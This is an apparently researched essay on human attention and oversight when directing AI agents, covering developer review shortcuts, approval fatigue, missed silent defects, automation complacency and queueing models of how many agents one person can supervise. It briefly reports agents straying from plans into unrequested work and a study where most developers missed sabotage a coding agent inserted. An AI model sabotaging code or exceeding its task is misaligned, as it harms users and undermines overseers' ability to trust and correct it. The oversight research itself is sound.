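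The diaries contained more than 4,000 distinct kinds of activity, so the researchers used a machine-learning method to find those that tended to occur together, which produced two patterns. "Managers" visit factories, spend time with production staff and suppliers, and usually meet people one at a time. "Leaders" spend much more time with other top executives and bring people from several departments together. The researchers scored each executive from 0 (pure manager) to 1 (pure leader). The average was 0.36, and most executives mixed the two.

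Firms run by leaders sold more. Among firms with similar numbers of employees and amounts of capital, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 7 percent higher sales. Leaders may improve firms, successful firms may choose leaders, or large and complicated firms may need their chief executives to hold this kind of meeting.

Bandiera and colleagues looked at about 200 firms with accounts from before and after the current executive's appointment. Before the appointment, productivity had grown no faster at firms that later appointed leaders than at firms that later appointed managers. Afterward, it rose more at the firms with leaders, but only from the third year. The difference was larger among 97 firms whose executives kept the diary during their first three years in the job. That makes it less likely that executives had simply adopted the leader pattern after their firms improved.

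This is reasonable evidence that something about the executive matters, but it would be stronger if executives had been assigned to firms at random. A board might have chosen a leader because it foresaw a change in its business, though it would have had to foresee the change about three years ahead. The researchers also can't separate behavior from personality. If leaders succeed because they are charismatic, a manager who copied their calendar might do worse than before.

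Many firms run by managers were as productive as those run by leaders, so the evidence doesn't suggest that every firm needs a leader. Other firms run by managers were far less productive, and Bandiera and colleagues infer that these needed leaders and didn't get them. In their model, 65 percent of firms have managers and about a quarter of those managers are in the wrong firm, so 17 percent of all firms are mismatched. A mismatch lowers productivity by an estimated 41 percent. The mismatched share is 36 percent in Brazil and India, and 5 percent in the four richer countries.

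The 17 percent figure is less certain than the diary findings. Nobody observed a mismatch directly, and the model assumes that every leader is in the right firm. Some firms with low productivity may have other problems.

The diaries also measure time rather than attention. An executive can think about something else throughout a two-hour finance meeting, and the diary will still show two hours of finance.

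### Stimulus, goals and feelings

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe three kinds of influence on what a person thinks about during those two hours. Attention can respond automatically to a stimulus, such as a loud noise or one's own name. It can follow the person's goals, memories and beliefs. Feelings such as boredom and curiosity can also make it more or less pleasant to keep attending to something.

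A stimulus draws attention mainly by contrast. A dot stands out when it moves faster or slower than the dots around it. A red warning on a director's screen will therefore stand out if the other messages are gray, but probably not if half of them are red too.

Goal-directed attention takes longer to direct than attention drawn by a stimulus, but it lasts longer. Goals also change which stimuli stand out, so someone on safari looking for tigers notices orange stripes more readily. But the two kinds of attention can interfere with each other. In an experiment that Loewenstein and Wojtowicz describe, people searched for a letter inside a diamond while other letters appeared in circles. They took significantly longer to find it when one of the circles was a different color, although the color had nothing to do with the task.

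Loewenstein and Wojtowicz treat feelings as a separate category because people can't choose what to feel but can choose how to respond. Boredom makes an activity unpleasant to continue, curiosity makes a particular topic attractive, and full absorption in an activity makes people want to carry on. These feelings spare people from constantly working out what deserves attention, but they are only a rough guide. Boredom can stop someone from practicing a language they want to learn, and curiosity can keep them reading gossip they know is unimportant.

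People also avoid paying attention to things that make them feel bad. Investors log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen, even on weekends, when the market is closed and there is nothing new to learn. They are also more likely to log in when the last stock they bought is doing well. A director might similarly prefer to look at a project that is going well, even though a failing one needs the attention more.

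### Choosing the urgent and missing the important

Deadlines can draw people away from more valuable work. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments in which people chose between tasks with different payoffs. People were more likely to choose the lower-paying task if it seemed about to expire. Doing urgent work first can make sense if its payoff is more certain or if there will be time for the important work afterward. The experimenters controlled for such reasons and still found the effect, so urgency itself seems to attract people.

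Choices in an experiment with small rewards may not predict how a manager treats a large project. But an agent waiting for an answer gives its director the same kind of reason to hurry. Leaving that agent idle may do almost no harm, while a plan that nobody has asked about could keep another agent doing the wrong work overnight.

Urgent problems are at least visible, but people can overlook something important even in work they have done for years. *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) studied experienced seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who tie small cuttings, called pods, to lines in the water. A survey showed that the farmers paid little attention to pod size. Trials on their own plots then suggested that pod size mattered and that the sizes they used were far from the best.

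The farmers who took part in the trials had access to the results, but they changed their methods only after the researchers gave them summaries that pointed out the relationship between pod size and yield. A farmer who assumes that pod size is unimportant doesn't keep track of it, and so never finds out that the assumption is wrong. These farmers had missed the relationship despite handling the pods and seeing the harvests for years.

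Directors seem likely to make this kind of mistake. For example, an agent's errors might depend on the age of its documentation, and its logs might contain enough information to show this. A director who has only thought about the wording of instructions could read those logs for months and keep rewriting the instructions. A summary that compared errors with the documentation's age would help, but someone would first have to think of that comparison.

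### When the subordinates are AI agents

The urgency and seaweed studies involve no subordinates, so there is little reason to expect different results when agents replace staff. The same is true of boredom, curiosity and the habit of taking goals in turn. The findings on chief executives are harder to apply, because leaders spend much of their time getting people from different departments to agree, and agents don't need persuading the way department heads do. The link between leaders and sales is therefore no reason to hold more meetings with agents. It may be more relevant to people who must coordinate with other directors.

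Human subordinates also compete for their manager's attention. Researchers call this issue selling. A middle manager who wants top executives to notice a problem gathers evidence, finds allies and picks a good moment to raise it. Executives may hear most about the issues with the best advocates, but lobbying also brings them information they hadn't asked for. AI agents have no careers to advance and no allies in other departments, so their director may get less of this distortion but also less of this information.

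Rewards also direct attention. Jonaityte and Warglien describe the economic argument that paying people more for one task draws their attention away from others, and report that workers paid by the piece are less likely to help colleagues. Directors of AI agents are paid too, so a company that rewards its engineers for the number of changes they merge should expect them to give less attention to whether each change was worth making.

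Research on delegation is partly relevant. Sadun reports that firms delegate more in regions where people generally trust each other. In the industries the Great Recession hit hardest, firms that had given more power to local plant managers did better than centralized ones, which Sadun and her colleagues attribute to flexibility and local knowledge. An agent can also have local knowledge, since it may have just read code or test results that the director has never seen. But a plant manager has usually spent years learning which local facts matter, and it isn't clear that an agent with the same facts would judge them as well.

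Fatigue affects both managers and staff. Joseph and colleagues discuss work suggesting that people engage more with an issue when meetings take account of tiredness, hunger and the need for caffeine. Agents don't get tired or hungry, which helps the work but doesn't always help the director. Employees stop sending their manager questions and drafts when they go home in the evening, whereas agents can keep producing them all night.

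Employees may also tell their manager that a goal is wrong, though they are less likely to if they don't trust the people around them. Joseph and colleagues describe an argument that such silence makes it harder for an organization to keep its attention on a crisis. An agent may also complete a badly chosen task without comment, not because it fears for its job but because neither its training nor its instructions lead it to object. A director can ask every agent to report what seemed wrong with its assignment, but with twenty agents, that adds twenty answers to read.

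## What people directing AI agents look at and what they miss

People who direct AI agents already leave much of what the agents write unread. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning while the agent was running.

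Developers put their effort in before and after the run. Beforehand, some wrote standing instructions or listed things the agent must never delete. Many drafted a plan with the agent and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. These pieces ran quickly, which is probably one reason developers saw little need to watch them. Some had also found that correcting an agent midway didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again, as OpenAI's engineers did with Symphony.

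Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The agents they used in mid-2025 also did smaller jobs than today's agents do. Interviews like these can show which habits developers have, but not how common those habits are or how many errors developers miss because of them.

### Shortcuts in review

Developers talked most about reviewing finished work, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts developers used for this. One was to check the plan and, if it looked right, assume the agent had followed it. One developer cared only about the plan and the result, and said nobody read everything in between. This saves a lot of time, but agents do depart from their plans. Another developer had seen them, after half an hour or an hour, start doing things nobody had asked for.

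Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if the tests captured everything the customer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. That is true, but someone still has to check that the tests are complete, which also takes attention. If the agent writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code.

They also skimmed. One looked over the function names and checked that the agent's changes matched the reasons it gave for them. This can reveal an unnecessary function, but an agent that misunderstood the task could give reasons that match its mistaken changes.

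Finally, developers tended to trust agents when working in areas they didn't know. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line and thought it looked fine, but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the answers agreed, though two agents can make the same mistake.

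Under rational inattention, uncertain work is worth checking only if looking at it would reduce the uncertainty. Trusting an agent most where one knows least can therefore be consistent with the theory, though it seems to be the opposite of what the theory recommends. Someone who can't judge Go code may learn little from reading it for ten minutes, and would do better to find a colleague who can judge it.

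Dhanorkar and colleagues explain the shortcuts with Simon's idea of bounded rationality, since developers don't have enough time to review everything thoroughly. How much they reviewed also depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews can't show whether the review was good enough, because nobody checked what the developers had missed.

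### Watching several agents at once

People running several agents mostly look for signs that one has stopped. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at once, the low end of the three to five that OpenAI's engineers found comfortable. Participants arranged windows side by side and glanced at spinners or blinking dots. They stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error or took unusually long. Questions and errors were the most urgent of these events, but participants missed them most consistently.

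A spinner shows that an agent is busy but not whether it is doing the right thing. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that collects each agent's status, and tested it with 16 developers who did similar tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, the developers completed tickets 63 percent faster and, at their peak, ran one more agent at once. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that needed it. Better displays seem to help people keep up with agents more than judge their work.

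This experiment compared having a dashboard with not having one. It didn't assign people different numbers of agents, so it can't show how many more errors get through with each agent added.

### Approvals and interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions one by one but step in more often. By default, the program asks for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that these requests lead to "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

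In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among those with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent, where a turn is one stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

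Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people simply stop caring. But an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment. In the other 91 percent of turns, the user may have been following closely or not watching at all.

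Many interruptions also had little to do with catching mistakes. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. People who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who distrusted it could have given up earlier.

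Anthropic tracked the length of turns over time rather than by users' experience. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Turn length grew steadily and didn't jump with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that users' trust and ambition contributed to the growth.

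At Anthropic, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. It is sensible to step in less as an agent improves. But on Anthropic's public service for developers, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds, so people may be supervising least closely where mistakes are hardest to see.

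A high approval rate is little evidence by itself of how carefully users review requests. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests. A perfectly careful user would do the same if 93 percent of the requests were harmless.

### Errors that passed the tests

To find out what people miss, researchers have to know where the errors are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

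For example, one program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. Laziness explains few of the failures, because in 65 of the 71 cases people did some checking beyond what the task required. The trouble was mostly in what they checked:

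| What happened with the silent defects | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checking addressed a specific risk in the task | 40 |
| Checking produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Participant then fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from people who read and edited the code directly. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, participants had the evidence in front of them but didn't recognize what it meant.

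In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed or failed to fix the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded. The time they spent was a better indicator of success. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself.

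People did better after learning that they had made mistakes. Halfway through, they saw the results of their first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Their checks were better aimed in the second half but no more frequent, and their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

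Skill in Python helped people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent of them and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Practice at directing agents may therefore not teach people how to check the agents' work, at least when they rarely find out what they missed.

Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person running laboratory experiments with a lead agent and several worker agents. The person detected 12, 12 and 26 percent of the worker agents' errors in three experiments. These low rates may reflect good use of attention, because the agents caught many errors themselves and the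 person could leave those to them. The figures also seem to cover only errors that somebody corrected, so they can't show how many errors neither the person nor the agents noticed.

### The AI employee called ALEX-3

People's beliefs about who produced a piece of work can also affect how well they check it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026). Wiles is at Boston University, and the others work for Boston Consulting Group's research institute. About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

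Wiles and colleagues gave each manager 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, and finance managers got budgets. The researchers told each manager, at random, that the drafts came from one of three sources: an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee named ALEX-3 whom the manager supervised, or a human employee named Alex. The documents were the same regardless of the stated source.

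The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors that a manager caught with the share of flagged items that were errors. Across all managers, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool had no significant effect on the F1 score or any other main outcome.

The label did matter to managers whose own companies already listed AI agents on organizational charts, who made up 23 percent of those surveyed:

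| Managers whose companies list AI agents on charts | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for another reviewer when asking carried a risk | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

The F1 score fell by about 16 percent, which news reports described as a fall in errors caught. The share of errors caught fell by 7 percentage points, from a little under 40 percent. Managers who thought the author was a human employee showed no such decline, so the effect doesn't seem to come from supervising a subordinate in general.

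Wiles suggested an explanation in the trade magazine HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. According to Wiles, people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve made it. Matthew Kropp, one of the Boston Consulting Group researchers, told Fortune that people were "passing the buck" by asking colleagues to review the work again.

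The results on extra review fit that complaint less well than they seem to. Managers who asked for another reviewer received a payout if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and a penalty if they had caught most of them. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. Managers in this group who heard that the author was an AI employee made the right choice about 17 percentage points more often than those who heard it was a tool. Although they checked less well, more of them acted as if they knew it. But the payoffs didn't account for the colleague's time, which is what worried Kropp.

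The 16 percent figure warrants caution. The paper is a preliminary draft, and if the same 23 percent took part in the experiment, only about 60 of these managers saw each version. The wording also differed in more than the label. The tool was something managers had "recently started using," whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, so managers may have given ALEX-3 credit for experience. Companies that put AI on their charts also differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues found that managers' AI use, industry and company size didn't explain the pattern.

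Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reported the drop in accuracy as if it applied to everyone who read about ALEX-3, but the paper doesn't find that it did. The draft also dates the experiment to January 2025, but the public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), gives January 2026, which is probably right.

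The label had a small effect compared with the number of errors reviewers missed regardless of it. At companies without AI on their charts, managers who thought a tool had written the drafts caught about 42 percent of the errors. They had only four minutes per document, but they were experienced reviewers who knew reviewing was their only task. A director who glances at a report between other jobs is unlikely to do better.

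### Why supervising machines is hard

Researchers worried about inattentive supervisors long before AI agents existed. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that automating the routine part of a job leaves the operator to handle the rare failures, with less practice and less idea of what the machine has been doing. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the related problem of operators who are "out of the loop" and struggle to take over when automation fails.

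Later work on aircraft, control rooms and hospitals distinguished several errors people make with automated systems. Complacency is monitoring a reliable machine less and less. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring is being more likely to agree with a recommendation seen before forming one's own view. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) summarizes research showing that complacency gets worse when people have several tasks and when a machine's reliability stays constant. Both conditions apply to someone directing five consistently reliable agents.

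The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies this history to agents. It argues that agents produce more than people can follow and ask for approval so often that people give it out of habit. It also argues that as people do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation that they need to supervise it.

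Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make errors even harder to notice. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to keep track of. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely read explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong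 or anchor the reader's judgment.

The evidence that attention lapses in the short term is much stronger than the evidence that skills decay. For skill decay, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on people's own reports and on studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who were better at Python caught more defects, which suggests that people who lost that skill would miss more. But people who often delegated work to agents caught no fewer defects than those who did so less often. This is some evidence against rapid decay, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

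The older research may also exaggerate the problem for some directors. Unlike a pilot, who can't rerun a landing, a developer can usually undo a change and try again. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. Many lapses therefore do little harm, but being able to undo a change doesn't help when nobody notices the error until customers have lost money.

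### Sensible neglect or missed danger

Light review can be sensible when agents are reliable, because ignoring some work can be the best use of limited attention. But it can also lead people to miss rare but serious errors. The same behavior can fit both descriptions, and a person may not know which one applies to them.

Suppose one result in 500 contains an error that would do $100,000 of harm, and a ten-minute check catches 40 percent of such errors, about the share of silent defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed. Each check then prevents $80 of harm on average. If an hour of attention is worth $240, as in the earlier example, the check costs $40, so the director should do it every time.

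The director is unlikely to learn this from experience. After 200 results, there is a 67 percent chance that no serious error has occurred. The chance that a director who checked every result would have caught none is higher, at 85 percent, because they miss most of the errors that do occur. Stopping would then seem sensible, because 33 hours of checking would have found nothing, but it would be a mistake.

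If the error did $10,000 of harm instead, a check would prevent only $8 of harm on average, and the director would be right to stop checking. The director's experience up to that point could be exactly the same in both cases. Conklin and colleagues make a similar point about alarms, citing a survey in which 83 percent of security teams' alerts were false. They argue that an operator who learns to ignore alerts is drawing a rational conclusion from past ones, but that ignoring them is catastrophic when a real attack arrives.

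Agents with similar average reliability can also need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. Presumably the second system gave better signals about which results needed review.

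In the studies so far, people seem fairly sensible about how much they check. They check more when the stakes are higher and when they have just learned of a mistake. Everyday users of AI told Dissanayake and colleagues the same in interviews before their experiment, and one participant in the experiment explained that the tasks had felt too unimportant for much effort. People seem much worse at knowing what their checks have achieved. Someone who checks only briefly because little is at stake should be unsure whether the work is right, but most people who missed defects were confident that it was.

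Some people also pass on bad work knowingly. Confluence (2026), a newsletter, reports a survey of 6,000 workers by Glean, which sells AI software for the workplace. 69 percent of the AI users surveyed admitted to passing on output they couldn't stand behind, which ranged from work they couldn't explain to work they believed was wrong. This broad definition probably inflates the figure. Still, these people had noticed a problem, and their light review may have made sense only for themselves, because somebody else would deal with the consequences.

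Several measurements would help tell sensible neglect from missed danger:

| What to measure | If light review is sensible | If people miss rare, costly errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that a thorough second review finds in accepted work | Too few or too cheap to justify more checking | Costly enough that more checking would have paid |
| Review time when the stakes rise but the work looks the same | Rises | Hardly changes |
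| Reviewers' own estimate of the chance that an error remains | Close to the true rate | Far too low |
| What people miss as they take on more agents | Mostly trivial errors | Costly errors as often as trivial ones |

The last of these needs an experiment that randomly assigns people two, four or eight agents and plants the same mixture of errors in each agent's work. Counting all missed errors together wouldn't be enough, because a sensible director should miss more errors with eight agents than with two.

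Mitchell and colleagues suggest that companies track whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same. This pattern is easy to record, but it would also appear if the agents had improved and people had rightly relaxed. It is informative only alongside a separate estimate of how often the agents are wrong.

A second review of accepted work could supply that estimate for common errors. But if an error occurs once in 500 results, reviewing 1,000 results would turn up only about two. Companies could instead plant errors, which Mitchell and colleagues also propose and call canaries. If the planted errors are frequent, though, reviewers will learn to expect them and check more carefully than usual, and if they are as rare as the real ones, it may take years to collect enough. Employees may also reasonably object to being tested in secret, especially if their managers use the results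 to judge their performance.

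## Deciding which agent's request to answer first

A finished result can usually wait for review, but an agent that has asked a question may sit idle until its director answers. When several agents ask at once, the director has to decide what order to answer them in. Engineers have studied this problem for people who operate several robots, and mathematicians have studied it more generally for any single server facing a queue, such as a shop's only cashier.

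### How many agents one person can run

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively, which they called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. If an agent can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of its director's time, the fan-out, or number of agents one person can direct, is 30/10 + 1 = 4. While the director deals with one agent, the other three are working.

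A longer neglect time doesn't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can go longer without attention without achieving more. They also imagine a robot that runs for a long time on orders written in formal logic, but the orders take so long to write that the robot needs more attention overall. The same could happen with a coding agent that runs for two hours after someone spends an hour writing its instructions. Its fan-out is 120/60 + 1, or three, lower than that of the agent that stops every half hour.

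Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving it instructions. A person has to understand the situation again after every switch between robots, and Olsen and Goodrich thought this step would probably limit fan-out most, however capable robots became.

The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that each robot needs help exactly when the person is free. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that robots spend waiting:

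fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waits five minutes before the director gets to it, fan-out falls from four to three.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with software that carried out routine actions unless the operator vetoed them. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

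Most of the waiting time came from problems that the operator hadn't noticed (63 percent in the easier sessions and 72 percent in the harder ones), rather than from the queue. One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. Operators who used it became so absorbed in adjusting the future schedule that they overlooked drones that needed them immediately.

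Long and colleagues found that developers who run AI agents also overlook waiting questions. A director can't rank a request they don't know about, so listing every open question probably comes before ranking them.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In a study of the new model, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one operator can manage. The new model also implies that actual fan-out falls as the gap between the operator's estimate and the robot's real ability widens. For example, suppose an agent can work alone for 30 minutes. A director who believes it can work for only 10 will keep returning early and will manage about two agents instead of four. A director who believes it can work for an hour will leave it stuck for 30 minutes.

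### Why a fully busy director is slow

Four agents that each need 10 minutes in every 40 would take up all of the director's time. The director could keep up only if requests arrived at perfectly regular intervals. Real requests come in bunches with gaps between them, and the director can't use the gaps to answer requests that haven't arrived yet.

The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random and take a random amount of time to answer. If a director can clear μ requests an hour and λ arrive, the average time from a request to its completed answer is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a director who can clear six an hour:

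| Requests per hour | Share of the director's time in use | Average number of open requests | Average time until the answer is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 5 | 60 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 19 | 200 minutes |

In every row, answering takes 10 minutes on average, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Going from 5 to 5.7 requests an hour uses only another 12 percent of the director's time but more than triples the delay. At six an hour, the queue would grow without limit because the director would have no spare time to clear a backlog.

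This model fits an expert who takes questions from many people's agents. A director with a few agents is better off, because an agent that is waiting for an answer usually doesn't ask anything else. Suppose each agent works for a random time averaging 30 minutes, then needs a random time averaging 10:

| Agents | Share of the director's time in use | Average number of agents working | Average time until the answer is complete |
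|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 1.4 | 12.5 minutes |
| 4 | 79% | 2.4 | 20 minutes |
| 6 | 95% | 2.8 | 33 minutes |
| 8 | 99% | 3.0 | 51 minutes |

Even with four agents, the number fan-out gives, only 2.4 are working on average instead of three. Using eight agents raises that average by 0.6 and more than doubles the time each waits for an answer. Adding more agents can't raise the average above three, because six answers an hour, each enough for half an hour of work, provide only three hours of work per hour.

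Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The table doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a hurried director answers as quickly and as well as a relaxed one. The 70 percent figure comes from studies of people who control vehicles in real time, and directors of office work may be able to be somewhat busier before they do worse.

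Directors may approach full use without planning to. Long and colleagues found that developers usually started extra agents to fill the time they spent waiting for the first one. One developer who ran five or six at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine." In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the developer Osmani (2026) recommends running as many agents as one can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit." Osmani's evidence is personal experience, but the arithmetic supports the advice. Besides allowing quick answers, spare time lets a director think about whether the agents are doing the right work, and someone who is busy 95 percent of the time has only about three minutes an hour for this.

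### What an interruption costs

A director often has to recall what an agent was doing before answering it. When the queue is busy, even a little extra time per answer can make agents wait much longer. If 4.5 requests arrive an hour and each takes 10 minutes to answer, the average request is answered 40 minutes after it arrives. If recalling the context adds two minutes to each answer, the director can answer only five requests an hour, and the average rises to two hours.

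Research on interruptions explains part of this burden. *Souffleur* (2026), which presents a display for conversations with voice assistants, reviews studies in which people often took many minutes to return to a task after an alert. People finished interrupted work faster, but with more stress and effort. One explanation for the delay is that people's memory of what they were trying to do fades while their attention is elsewhere. Reminders help them recall it faster, as do a warning before the interruption and a moment to rehearse the goal.

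Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, half of whom kept written records of what each agent had tried and decided. One developer said that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember what they had told the agent in another to do. Long and colleagues' dashboard summarizes each session, and developers who used it reported spending less effort on tracking and switching less often. Since the dashboard also planned the work and flagged questions, the experiment can't show how much the summaries contributed.

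Directors can also save up requests and answer several in one sitting, as Osmani recommends for reviews. Suppose a request arrives every half hour, and the director needs 10 minutes to get back into their own work after each interruption. They spend 40 minutes refocusing if they answer four requests separately, but only 10 if they answer them together when the fourth arrives. By then, however, the first agent has waited 90 minutes, the second 60 and the third 30, a total of three hours.

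The better choice depends on the shadow prices of attention and compute. At $240 for an hour of attention and $15 for an agent-hour, as in an earlier example, saving up the requests gains $120 of attention and loses $45 of agents' work. Saving them up would be a mistake if the first agent were holding up a product launch and each hour of delay cost $100, because that agent's wait alone would cost $150.

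*Calm Agent* (2026) describes the same conflict. Grouping requests interrupts people less often but can delay an urgent decision, while giving one task priority makes the others easy to overlook. The paper suggests keeping questions that can wait quietly available and giving urgent ones a stronger signal, but someone or something still has to decide which questions are urgent.

### Ranking requests one at a time

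Olsen and Goodrich compare three ways to choose the next robot. The system can present each robot in turn, like a security monitor that cycles through its cameras. This takes no thought, but an intruder may get past one camera while the guard is looking at another. The operator can choose from a display of all the robots, which usually leads to better choices but takes longer as the number of robots grows. Or the system can calculate which robot most needs help. But a bad calculation can be worse than taking turns. A system that looks for movement will show the guard trees waving in the wind, and one that looks for lack of progress will keep returning the operator to a robot with a broken wheel.

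If all delays are equally costly, answering the quickest request first minimizes the average time to completion. With a 2-minute request and a 20-minute one, that average is 12 minutes if the short one goes first and 21 if the long one does. When delays have different costs, answering requests in descending order of cost per minute of delay divided by minutes needed minimizes the total cost. This rule goes back to a 1956 paper by Wayne Smith. If each minute of delay costs $1 for the short request and $15 for the long one, the ratios are 0.5 and 0.75, so the long request should go first.

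People may benefit less from such rules than theory predicts. Lewis, Chien and colleagues (2014), in *Task switching and single vs. multiple alarms for supervisory control*, tested displays for people supervising several robots. Some displays flagged every robot in trouble and let the operator choose, while others flagged one at a time, either the first to fail or the quickest to fix. In both experiments, directing operators to a single robot worked less well than predicted.

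Lewis and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to switch tasks when they haven't chosen to switch. In *Task switching and cognitively compatible guidance for control of multiple robots* (2014), they revisited experiments in which guiding people to a demonstrably better choice of robot had brought no improvement. A tool for people directing AI agents might therefore do better to show the few most important requests than to dictate which one to answer next, though these experiments concern robots and don't test that design.

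### When an agent should ask

All of these rules take the requests as given. But an AI agent can often do something other than ask. It may be able to find the answer in old emails or project records, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model when agents that rely on the same person for answers should search, work or ask, and which question that person should answer first.

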